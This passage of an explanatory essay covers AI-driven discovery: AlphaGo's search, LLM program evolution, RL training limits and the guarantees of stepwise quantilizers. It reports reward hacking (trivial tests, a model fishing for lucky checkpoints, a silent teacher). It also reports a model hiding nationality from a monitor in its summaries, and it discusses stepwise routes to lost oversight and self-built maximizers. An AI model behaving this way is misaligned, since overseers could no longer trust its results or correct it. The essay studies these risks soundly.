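The average score was about 0.68 between runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.37 between AI and human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. In 68% of cases, Opus followed the same logical path as the human proof, with citations at a different level of detail, and in 27% it took a different path. Different paths were much more common for propositions with long human proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different path in 7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 35%.

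Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". It suggests that models often write a proof in smaller steps than people do, and that a step can be ordinary for a model but unusual for a human author. Part of the difference may come from Heath leaving obvious assumptions unstated, and the study has no second human author to show how much people vary. Euclid had also already chosen the 465 propositions and their order, whereas someone searching for a new proof has to find the intermediate results.

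### Whether the solved problems were the ones that decompose

These results show that some problems did not need the new concepts experts thought they would. People who understand the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis have said that it needed none. Provisional evidence suggests the same of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts may often believe a problem needs a new concept only because the combinations people have tried did not work.

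In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argued in August that in nearly all AI successes, the system looked for an example, such as a counterexample or a better construction. He contrasted this with the work of Évariste Galois, who invented a new kind of object, the group, to explain which equations have solutions of a certain form. Gangloff suggested that a system that only recombines existing ideas could never take such a step, however long it ran.

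The two Riemann results came after Gangloff's paper and concern every zero of a function, so AI no longer succeeds mainly by finding examples. Nobody has yet identified a new concept in either proof that compares with Galois's groups, so the results don't refute his main claim. But they suggest that mathematicians can get further without such concepts than many had assumed.

The sample may still be misleading. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the number of attempts and the amount of human help often go unreported. If AI systems try many problems and solve only those that break into manageable steps, the solved problems will make mathematics as a whole look more decomposable than it is.

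Tao describes one project that avoids this bias. First Proof collects research problems whose contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online. For seven of the ten problems in its second batch, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable solution, typically for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The organizers chose the problems in advance, so the results include the three failures. But people had already solved all ten, so the test excludes problems that need a step nobody has managed to take.

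The Riemann hypothesis is also less open to this objection than most of the solved problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that people had for decades named it as the sign of very powerful AI, so nobody can say that AI developers picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. However, it is only one problem, and Alpöge chose the direction that led to the proof.

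Even a complete list of successes and failures would not show the size of the largest step in a successful proof. A search program can find and keep a move that its own policy rated unlikely, and the finished proof does not record that rating. For the Riemann hypothesis, researchers could give a model Alpöge's toy problem, with no later material, and count how often it proposes a chain of √X lifts. They could also withhold the toy problem and count how often the model proposes looking for one. If the second rate were far lower than the first, most of the surprise would lie in deciding to look for a toy problem.

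## AI search that finds what its own policy rated improbable

The best-known case of a program choosing a move that its own policy rated very unlikely comes from Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game went against centuries of accepted wisdom and helped it win. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a one in 10,000 chance of being used, or about 13 bits of surprisal. The estimate came from a network that had learned to predict human moves, and AlphaGo used a network of this kind to guide its search.

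### How a search overrules its policy

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in online games between strong players, and could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations, each of which followed one line of play. At every turn, the simulation took the move with the highest value of

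Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that took this move, and P is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gave it. N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher prior and shrinks as more simulations take them. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move that the most simulations had taken.

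Under this rule, a low prior delays a move but doesn't exclude it. If all the moves look equally good so far, the search divides its simulations among them in proportion to their priors. A move with prior P then gets its first visit after about 1/P simulations, or about 10,000 for a prior of one in 10,000.

The search takes longer to try an improbable move if another move already looks better. An untried move has n = 0, so its bonus is cP√N, which must grow to match the difference in value, d. That takes about (d/(cP))² simulations. If c is 1 and d is 0.1, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the search first tries a move with a prior of one in a thousand after about 10,000 simulations, and a move with a prior of one in 10,000 after about a million. Once a simulation has tried the move, the value network's estimate of the new position counts towards Q. If that estimate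 is favourable, more simulations follow and the prior matters less and less.

The policy network produced its probabilities in only three milliseconds, so they resemble a strong player's first impression. Google DeepMind also put the chance of Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it, at one in 10,000. A base distribution that imitated Lee after several minutes of thought might have rated both moves much higher. A stepwise quantilizer that used the policy network as its base distribution and drew from the best tenth of moves would have played move 37 at most one time in a thousand.

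Go suits this kind of search unusually well because the program can simulate any line of play exactly, take back every mistake, and determine for certain who has won.

### Programs that improve programs

Evolutionary program search applies the same combination of proposals and scores to mathematics and engineering. A person supplies a simple starting program and another program that scores candidate solutions. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes an altered version, which the system runs and scores. The system then includes high-scoring versions in later prompts.

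*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which used this method on the cap-set problem. The problem asks how many cards from the game Set can be collected without including a set. With eight features of three kinds each, there are 6,561 possible cards. A fixed program built a collection by repeatedly adding the highest-priority card that did not complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities, starting from one that gave every card the same priority. The search found a function that produces a collection of 512 cards, more than any previously found. The team's results took around a million proposals.

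FunSearch also kept its programs in several separate groups and periodically replaced the programs in the worst half of the groups with copies of good programs from the others. This resembles Sewall Wright's divided population and serves the same purpose, which is to avoid getting stuck on a local peak. The researchers also contributed by reading one of the discovered programs and noticing a symmetry in it that let them extend the result.

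AlphaEvolve, a more recent Google DeepMind system, has the same two parts. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe them as a generator, which alters the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides. A good evaluator can be hard to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. People therefore supply much of the information these searches use to measure progress.

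*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) illustrates how such a signal can help. The problem is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible without creating a forbidden pattern, a block of rows and columns whose crossings all hold 1s. The researchers gave illegal grids partial credit rather than none, based on how few forbidden patterns a grid contained compared with a random grid with the same number of 1s. This lets a search pass through illegal grids on its way to a better legal one. They ran 51 experiments, each with at least 300 rounds of proposals, and improved several known bounds.

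In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 121 runs from four systems, with 10,672 different programs, or about 88 per run. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was typically six steps long on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. This suggests roughly one proposal in 15 or 20 became part of the successful line, which puts the size of each step at about four bits.

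An average of four bits can include a much larger step, as in the well-studied problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) found that every run that came within 1% of the AlphaEvolve result had stopped placing the circles by hand-written rules and instead called a standard optimization routine to adjust them. One run made this change in generation 13, while another went 437 generations without it. If each generation had a 1% chance of making the change, only about one run in 80 would go that long without it.

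Many programmers would consider calling an optimizer an obvious step. The model may have given it a low probability because its prompts contained earlier programs with hand-written rules, which it tended to continue. If so, the surprisal came from the earlier programs in the prompt, and starting again with an empty prompt might have reduced it.

Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar pattern across their runs. Most edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that brought in an outside library were much more likely than others to improve the score. However, there were only 104 of these library edits, and human checkers often disagreed with the automatic labels for this type of edit. Much of the later progress was ordinary tuning. When the team took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings automatically, with only 24 trials each, 13 matched or beat the final result of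 the run.

Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the exact prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals, but they typically reached 76% of the original score. The team concludes that the gains were broadly reproducible. That seems too generous, because a new program can reach 76% of a breakthrough's score without improving on the program that preceded the breakthrough. Ten repeats are also too few to distinguish a step with a 2% chance from one with a 0.01% chance.

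A new record doesn't always show that the search contributed much. In September 2026, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reported ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, using Claude Fable 5.1 with at most 40 rounds and a budget of $30. The total improvement was 5%, but in all ten cases the starting program beat the old record before any evolution. The same project set no record for 26 circles, a size several other groups had worked on. The larger sizes had probably just received little attention.

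### Whether training adds anything the base model lacked

A search can also change the policy. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts mathematics or programming tasks, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

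The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model, which has not had this training, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model still solves only one.

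In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held for mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, which suggests that training had mostly selected from what the base model could already produce.

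Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the researchers read the working for a sample of hard problems. On one test, the base model solved 25 problems only rarely, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Programming tests, where guessing hardly ever works, showed the same trend.

The cause is probably the small number of attempts during training. In the team's own comparison of training methods, a model made eight attempts at each problem. A correct answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of such batches, so training rarely reinforces it. Meanwhile, answers that already succeed fairly often become more common, and the rest become rarer. Silver and colleagues had seen something similar in Go. Their search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one they had trained by reinforcement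 learning, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which did not preserve the variety. The model did about as well as before with one attempt but much worse with 128. They tested only one penalty strength.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training was too short; they had left open whether much longer training would change their result. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They penalized KL divergence from a reference model but periodically replaced that reference with the current model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

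Another reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not met in training, including longer chains. This is closer to how breakthroughs might happen, because each operation was familiar and only the combination was new. But the operations were artificial, and the researchers had made sure the model knew them.

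Starting with easier versions of a problem can also help, as it did with Amani and colleagues' parity puzzle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that training with such a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

By late 2026 the two sets of results look compatible. Short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Longer training, or training that builds up from easier problems, can make a model likely to give answers that its base model would almost never have produced. It does this by raising the probability of one step at a time, and it needs problems where a program can reward partial success. It is unclear how far this goes in the strongest systems. Their developers do not usually release the base models, so outsiders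 can't sample them thousands of times on the problems behind the proofs of 2026.

### Long searches with an unreliable checker

Checking the final answer to a long problem gives feedback too late to guide each step. Some systems therefore use a *process verifier*, a model that scores a partial answer, such as the first ten lines of a proof. A verifier trained on examples will make mistakes, and small mistakes add up over a long search.

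*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) shows that verifier errors that look harmless at a single step can compound and make standard methods fail. For example, if a verifier overrates partial answers on the same wrong path by 10% at each of 100 steps, that path can become about 14,000 times as likely as it should be.

Returning to an earlier point after a mistake can make a search much shorter. A searcher who chooses each step of a 100-step proof correctly 95% of the time, and never goes back, finishes correctly only 0.6% of the time. Starting again after every failed proof, they would need about 17,000 steps on average. If each mistake instead becomes obvious three steps later and the searcher returns to the last good point, each mistake wastes four steps and the whole proof takes about 121.

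The practical difficulty is knowing when to go back. Earlier methods used settings their designers chose by trial and error. Rohatgi and colleagues use a random walk adapted from a 1989 method by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum. At each point, the program either deletes the last step or adds a new one. The weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current partial answer. The weight for each addition is the model's probability for that step multiplied by the verifier's score for the longer answer.

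A small example with invented scores shows how this corrects an error. A partial answer has two possible continuations, each with a probability of one half, and the verifier scores them 0.3 and 0.1. An accurate score for the partial answer would be their average, 0.2. The weights for going forward are then 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.2, so the program goes back half the time. If the verifier had mistakenly scored the partial answer 0.6, the program would go back three times out of four. The continuations of an overrated partial answer score lower on average than it does, so the walk tends to leave it. The errors at successive steps no longer multiply, although the walk takes longer than a search that only goes forward.

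Backtracking can't correct a wrong final test. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on hidden tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had done worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems they attempted, despite improving their public scores. Backtracking also requires steps that the searcher can undo. A program can delete a line of a proof and try another, but a chemist can't recover a sample that a failed reaction has used up.

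### A training method that two models did not find

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could repeat a recent advance in AI research. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had published too recently for either model to have seen.

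*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced that method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt, while this method gives a training signal for each token. The model receives detailed feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and recalculates the probability of each token given that feedback. A token whose probability falls sharply probably contributed to the error. Training then moves the model's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones.

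OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol initially appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. Epoch AI corrected for this and reduced the figure to 15%, and most of the gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

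One possible explanation is slow feedback, since testing each idea takes a training run. Models do better when results come quickly. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, models tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. Fable 5 cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the same model beat the previous best in a speedrun to train an image classifier.

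But total computing doesn't explain the difference. Fable 5's best run in the Prime Intellect test lasted 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, little more than half of what Epoch AI allowed. The kind of progress available probably mattered more. The small-model record came from many separate adjustments that a model could test and keep one at a time. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. The self-distillation method depends more on a single idea, and a model without that idea may have had few useful partial results to build on.

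A missing idea can't be the whole explanation either. Epoch AI repeated the test with two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, but fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several experiments gave poor results.

That looks like poor judgement about when to give up, and the Prime Intellect runs suggest that this judgement varies greatly between models. Almost all the models in those runs found the same winning ideas, but weaker ones rejected an idea after a single test or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made the result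 worse separately but better together, so it could get past a short run of harmful changes to reach an improvement when tests took few resources.

Epoch AI's test covers only one human discovery, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar contrast between tasks with easily checked results, where agents now make progress, and research in general.

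## What a system that chooses each step conservatively can reach and guarantee

In the twelve-step example, an expert has a one in ten chance of taking each step. A quantilizer that chooses whole plans, with q = 1/1000, has at most a one in a billion chance of picking the right one. Choosing one step at a time makes the quantilizer more likely to succeed but less safe.

Suppose a stepwise quantilizer has q = 1/10 and its evaluator, which scores the moves, always ranks the right move first. The base distribution gives that move a probability of 1/10, so it makes up the entire top tenth and the system is certain to take it. This holds at every step, so the system always completes the plan.

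The evaluator provides all the information used to select the right moves here. Identifying the best tenth of the moves provides about 3.3 bits per step, or about 40 bits over twelve steps. The value of q also has to suit the problem. With q = 1/5, the right move is only half of what the system draws from, and the system's chance of completing the plan falls to one in 4,096.

A simple way to build something similar is to sample several moves from an imitating model and keep the best. Ten samples include the right move 65% of the time, which gives a 0.6% chance of completing the plan. Fifty samples per step raise the chance of completing the plan to 94%, for a total of 600 samples, whereas sampling whole plans would take about a trillion.

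### What happens to the guarantee

A stepwise quantilizer can multiply the probability of any move by at most 1/q. Over n moves these factors multiply. The world's responses are equally likely whoever makes the moves, so they cancel, and

probability of a sequence under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)ⁿ × its probability under the base distribution.

If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by the harm each sequence does and adding up over all sequences gives

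expected harm from the stepwise quantilizer ≤ (1/q)ⁿ × expected harm from the base distribution.

With q = 1/10 and twelve steps, the stepwise quantilizer's multiplier is 10¹², compared with 1,000 for the whole-plan quantilizer. Suppose experts would cause a certain disaster once in a billion plans. The whole-plan quantilizer would cause it at most once in a million plans. The stepwise quantilizer's upper limit on the probability of disaster reaches 100% after nine steps, so it provides no guarantee from then on.

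KL divergence also accumulates, but by adding instead of multiplying. Cohen and colleagues note that a model's total divergence from its base is the expected sum of its divergences at each step. A stepwise quantilizer with q = 1/10 diverges from the base by about 3.3 bits at each step, or 40 bits over the whole plan.

A limit that looks strict for one step can therefore be loose for a long task. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, derives such a limit for a common training method that restricts how much one update can change each token's probability. If the change is held to 20%, the divergence is at most about a third of a bit per token, but it could still exceed 300 bits over a thousand-token answer. The actual total is usually much smaller because small increases and decreases largely cancel.

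Some calculations avoid this growth by giving less weight to later steps. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) does so for a related problem, where it is uncertain how the world responds. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the total is at most a hundred times the limit for one step, however long the task. But a disaster at step 500 is as bad as one at step 5, so this weighting suits rewards better than safety.

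The limit on harm grows exponentially with the number of steps only because one step can set up the next. If a system answers twelve unrelated letters, and the harm from each answer depends only on that answer, a stepwise quantilizer with q = 1/10 causes at most ten times the base distribution's total expected harm. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to linked decisions, in which each action affects the next situation. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty on the reward at each step, not as an arbitrary property of the whole plan, and shows that a computer can find the best such policy in a reasonable time. However, many disasters depend on a particular combination of steps, and a penalty on separate steps captures that only if the description of each situation includes what the system has already done.

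### The same limit but different plans

A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 10⁻¹² has the same harm multiplier as the twelve-step quantilizer, but the two can choose very different plans.

Suppose two plans would both cure a disease. The first has twelve steps, each of which an expert would take one time in ten. The second has eleven steps that any expert would take and one that an expert would take once in a trillion times. Both plans have 40 bits of surprisal. The whole-plan quantilizer picks whichever plan scores higher, which may be the second. The stepwise quantilizer can raise the probability of the one-in-a-trillion step only tenfold, to one in 100 billion, so it almost always chooses the first plan.

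Although the general limit doesn't reflect it, a stepwise quantilizer is fairly safe against single drastic actions, as long as the base distribution gives them a tiny probability in every situation. Suppose a disaster requires one such action, such as releasing an untested organism, and experts would take it with probability at most one in a million in any situation the system meets. At q = 1/10, the system takes it with probability at most one in 100,000 at each step. Over twelve steps the total risk is at most about one in 8,000, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

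### Three ways to miss the discovery

An evaluator that is sometimes wrong can ruin a long plan. If it picks the right move 80% of the time and the system can't go back, the chance of getting all twelve steps right is 0.8¹², or about 7%. For an even chance, the evaluator has to be right about 94% of the time. A 7% chance may still be good enough if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognize, since about fifteen attempts would produce one success on average. Backtracking can improve the odds further.

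A single very improbable step is a more serious obstacle. If an expert would take each of eleven steps one time in ten but the remaining step only one time in a million, the system can raise the chance of that step to at most one in 100,000. It could use a q of 10⁻⁶ for that step, but it would have to identify which step needed it, and the harm multiplier for the whole plan would rise to 10¹⁷.

The third obstacle is a valley, where a necessary step makes things look worse. If the system scores moves by immediate improvement, that step will fall outside the best tenth and the system will never take it, even though an expert would take it one time in ten. In this case quantilization is worse than plain imitation.

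The table gives the chance of completing each plan, assuming that the whole-plan quantilizer scores finished plans correctly and so isn't affected by a bad-looking step in the middle.

| Plan | Imitation | Whole-plan quantilizer, q = 1/1000 | Stepwise quantilizer, q = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve steps at one in ten | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | Certain |
| The same, with a stepwise evaluator that is right 80% of the time | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 7% |
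| Eleven steps at one in ten and one at one in a million | 1 in 100,000 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Twelve steps at one in ten, one of which looks like a setback | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | None |

A system could get past steps that look bad on their own but lead to something better if its evaluator scored each step by where it is likely to lead. The system's safety then depends on whether those predictions can be trusted.

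### Disasters made of ordinary steps

A stepwise quantilizer can reach a disaster in the same way that it reaches a discovery. If a disaster takes twelve steps, each of which an expert would take one time in ten, experts would cause it by chance about once in a trillion times. A stepwise quantilizer whose evaluator favours each of those steps would cause it every time. This is the main objection to relying on unsurprising steps for safety.

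Even if the evaluator doesn't value harm, it can favor a harmful series of steps that also produces something it does value. For example, an engineer under pressure to finish a job might ask for wider access to a computer system, turn off an alarm that keeps going off, and set a program to run overnight without supervision. Each of these steps is common and helps finish the job, but together they could leave a dangerous program running with nobody watching.

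*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of this problem in a language model. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same output, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. The researchers had told the model to start as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows how such a strategy can arise but not how often it would.

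The symmetry isn't complete, because experts react to danger. A chemist whose flask starts to smoke will probably turn off the heat. Suppose the danger in a twelve-step disaster becomes visible after eight steps, and from then on an expert would continue only one time in a million. The stepwise quantilizer would then take the ninth step at most one time in 100,000. This protection requires a warning signal that experts would recognize in time, much as a discovery requires a progress signal. Trivial tests gave the judge no such warning, and a slow loss of oversight wouldn't either.

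An ordinary step can also remove the restriction on later ones. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. Researchers often write programs that search for the best solution to a problem, so a base distribution that imitates researchers would give writing such a program a fair probability. The new program would be an ordinary maximizer, and its whole search would count as one step.

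### Situations the experts never met

So far we have assumed that the base distribution accurately records what experts would do. In practice it would be a model that has learned from examples, and research soon leads to situations that none of the examples cover. Cohen and colleagues proved how badly an idealized imitator can perform in such situations. Their imitator considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the experts' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

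Any explanation that fits the experts' behaviour so far has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts whatever earns the highest score. The experts' past behaviour therefore can't count against the twin. The imitator assigns the twin less weight because its program is longer, but if it is 20 bits longer, it still has about a millionth of the original's weight. After the event, the imitator must therefore assign at least roughly that much probability to a switch to pure maximization, even if the experts would never behave that way.

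After the switch, every further action fits the twin's predictions. The imitator therefore assigns higher probability to similar actions, and the later ones add little to the KL divergence. An action can then be probable given the history without being something an expert would do, because the history includes the system's own strange behaviour.

A stepwise quantilizer with q = 1/10 would usually block a switch that takes a single 20-bit step, since its chance of taking that step is about one in 100,000. But if the same switch can happen over seven steps of slightly less than three bits each, the system could take all of them with certainty. Cohen and colleagues say more training data helps very little, because there are nearly always simple events that have not happened yet. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of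 training data.

Their experiment shows part of this in a real language model. The model played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. A second copy of the same base model wrote those replies. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence over the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the larger limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the 20 nats in the first few turns, and after that the base model also gave continued silence a high probability.

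An automatic judge comparing transcripts preferred the original model's teaching to this silent teacher's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment did not test the part of the theory in which the simplest strategy is to maximize reward.

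They also propose an imitator that asks for help. It keeps every explanation of the experts' behavior that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 60%, 40% and 0%. The lowest values are 60%, 20% and 0%, which add up to 80%, so the system asks a person what to do in the remaining 20% of cases. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the experts would.

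Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this for a large model. It would probably ask for help most often in new situations, which is where discoveries happen. It also doesn't solve the symmetry problem, because some disasters result from ordinary steps that experts would take.

### Sharing a fixed budget

A designer can restore the original guarantee by fixing a multiplier for the whole plan and dividing it among the steps. If the total is 1,000 and there are twelve steps, each step can have a multiplier of about 1.78, because 1.78¹² is about 1,000. With a perfect evaluator, the system then takes each right step about 18% of the time and has a one in a billion chance of completing the plan, the same as the whole-plan quantilizer. Using the whole multiplier on three steps and imitating experts on the other nine gives the same chance. A multiplier of 1,000 is about 10 bits, so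 either division reduces the plan's improbability from 40 bits to about 30.

The plan has a probability of one in a trillion only if the expert gets one try at each step. If experts can tell when a step has failed, and would try up to fifty times before giving up, they complete all twelve steps 94% of the time. A system that imitated them would do equally well without any budget. Experts who give up after ten tries succeed only 0.6% of the time, but a 10-bit budget could in principle cover that gap of just over seven bits by making the system more persistent. A safe system mainly needs to keep trying when the steps are small, reversible and easy to check, but it needs to depart far from ordinary behaviour when it cannot tell whether a step has failed or when a step is large.

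Developers can enforce KL budgets in some kinds of training. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a way to keep a policy's measured divergence near a chosen value by adjusting its training. On five simulated tasks, the divergence differed from the target by 5% on average. This control is useful, but it doesn't show that a given amount of divergence is safe, since the silent teacher also stayed within its budget. Limiting each step as well as the total would have stopped the teacher from using so much of the budget at the start, though it might still have drifted into silence more slowly.

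Some people discussing quantilizers online have suggested that moderate steps might have another, poorly understood benefit even though the original guarantee is lost. One plausible benefit is that people can follow a series of ordinary steps and stop the system when they see where it is going. This would depend on who was watching and how much time they had, so researchers would have to measure it.

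### Approval without reward for results

Another reply is to change the score instead of the base distribution. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step is credited with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a trick that brings reward later. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The overseer judges without seeing what happens next. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

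In the programming experiment, this method gave a lower measured reward than ordinary training but better programs. In a second experiment, the model rewrote invented loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor rarely noticed. With stepwise approval, changing the nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

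The approval has to be independent of results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's result as the approval, the first model learned to influence the copy, and the hidden signals came back.

An overseer can recognize a good step without being able to think of it, so a system trained in this way can do better than its overseer. In theory, if the overseer's approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each new position, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. This kind of training suits discoveries whose steps look promising once somebody proposes them, as the correct pairing of the DNA bases did.

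A system that chooses each step conservatively is poorly suited to leaps. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for such a system to achieve, because people did not see the move's purpose at the time. In their safest form of approval, the overseer judges how much a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally, which excludes any plan the overseer couldn't complete. They usually prefer that the overseer judge how useful the step would be if the system continued, because this allows more ambitious plans.

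Approval also removes only the incentive to combine steps for a hidden purpose. The system may still combine them that way by accident or out of habits from earlier training. A single harmful step can also earn approval, such as writing a program that contains a list of the expected answers to its tests. The steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge well.

Choosing the steps an overseer rates highest also makes harmful steps more likely to be chosen when the overseer wrongly rates them highly. Suppose 1% of the possible moves at each step are harmful ones that the overseer wrongly rates highly. A stepwise quantilizer with q = 1/10 would choose one up to 10% of the time, and the chance of choosing at least one over twelve steps would be as high as 72%.

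### Tests and judgements so far

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expected quantilizers and similar designs to have "a significant performance cost" because they restrict all of a system's planning and action equally, and it did not think the benefits would justify the lost performance. It was more hopeful about stepwise approval, which it called a notable exception among methods that mostly had not been tested in frontier systems.

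The judgement about quantilizers was an expectation rather than an experimental result, and the twelve-step example suggests that it is too simple for the stepwise version. That version can perform very well with a good evaluator, but it does so by giving up most of the guarantee that made quantilizers attractive, so a developer would need another reason to trust it.

The early experiments don't settle the matter. The quantilizers that Carey tested in 2019 ranked recordings of whole games and learned to imitate the best ones, rather than choosing from the best moves at each step, and the tasks needed no discovery. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer was still an open problem. Sampling a few moves and keeping one of the best is easy to program, but it is much harder to find a base distribution that stays trustworthy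 in new situations and an evaluator that can recognize progress without favouring a disaster.
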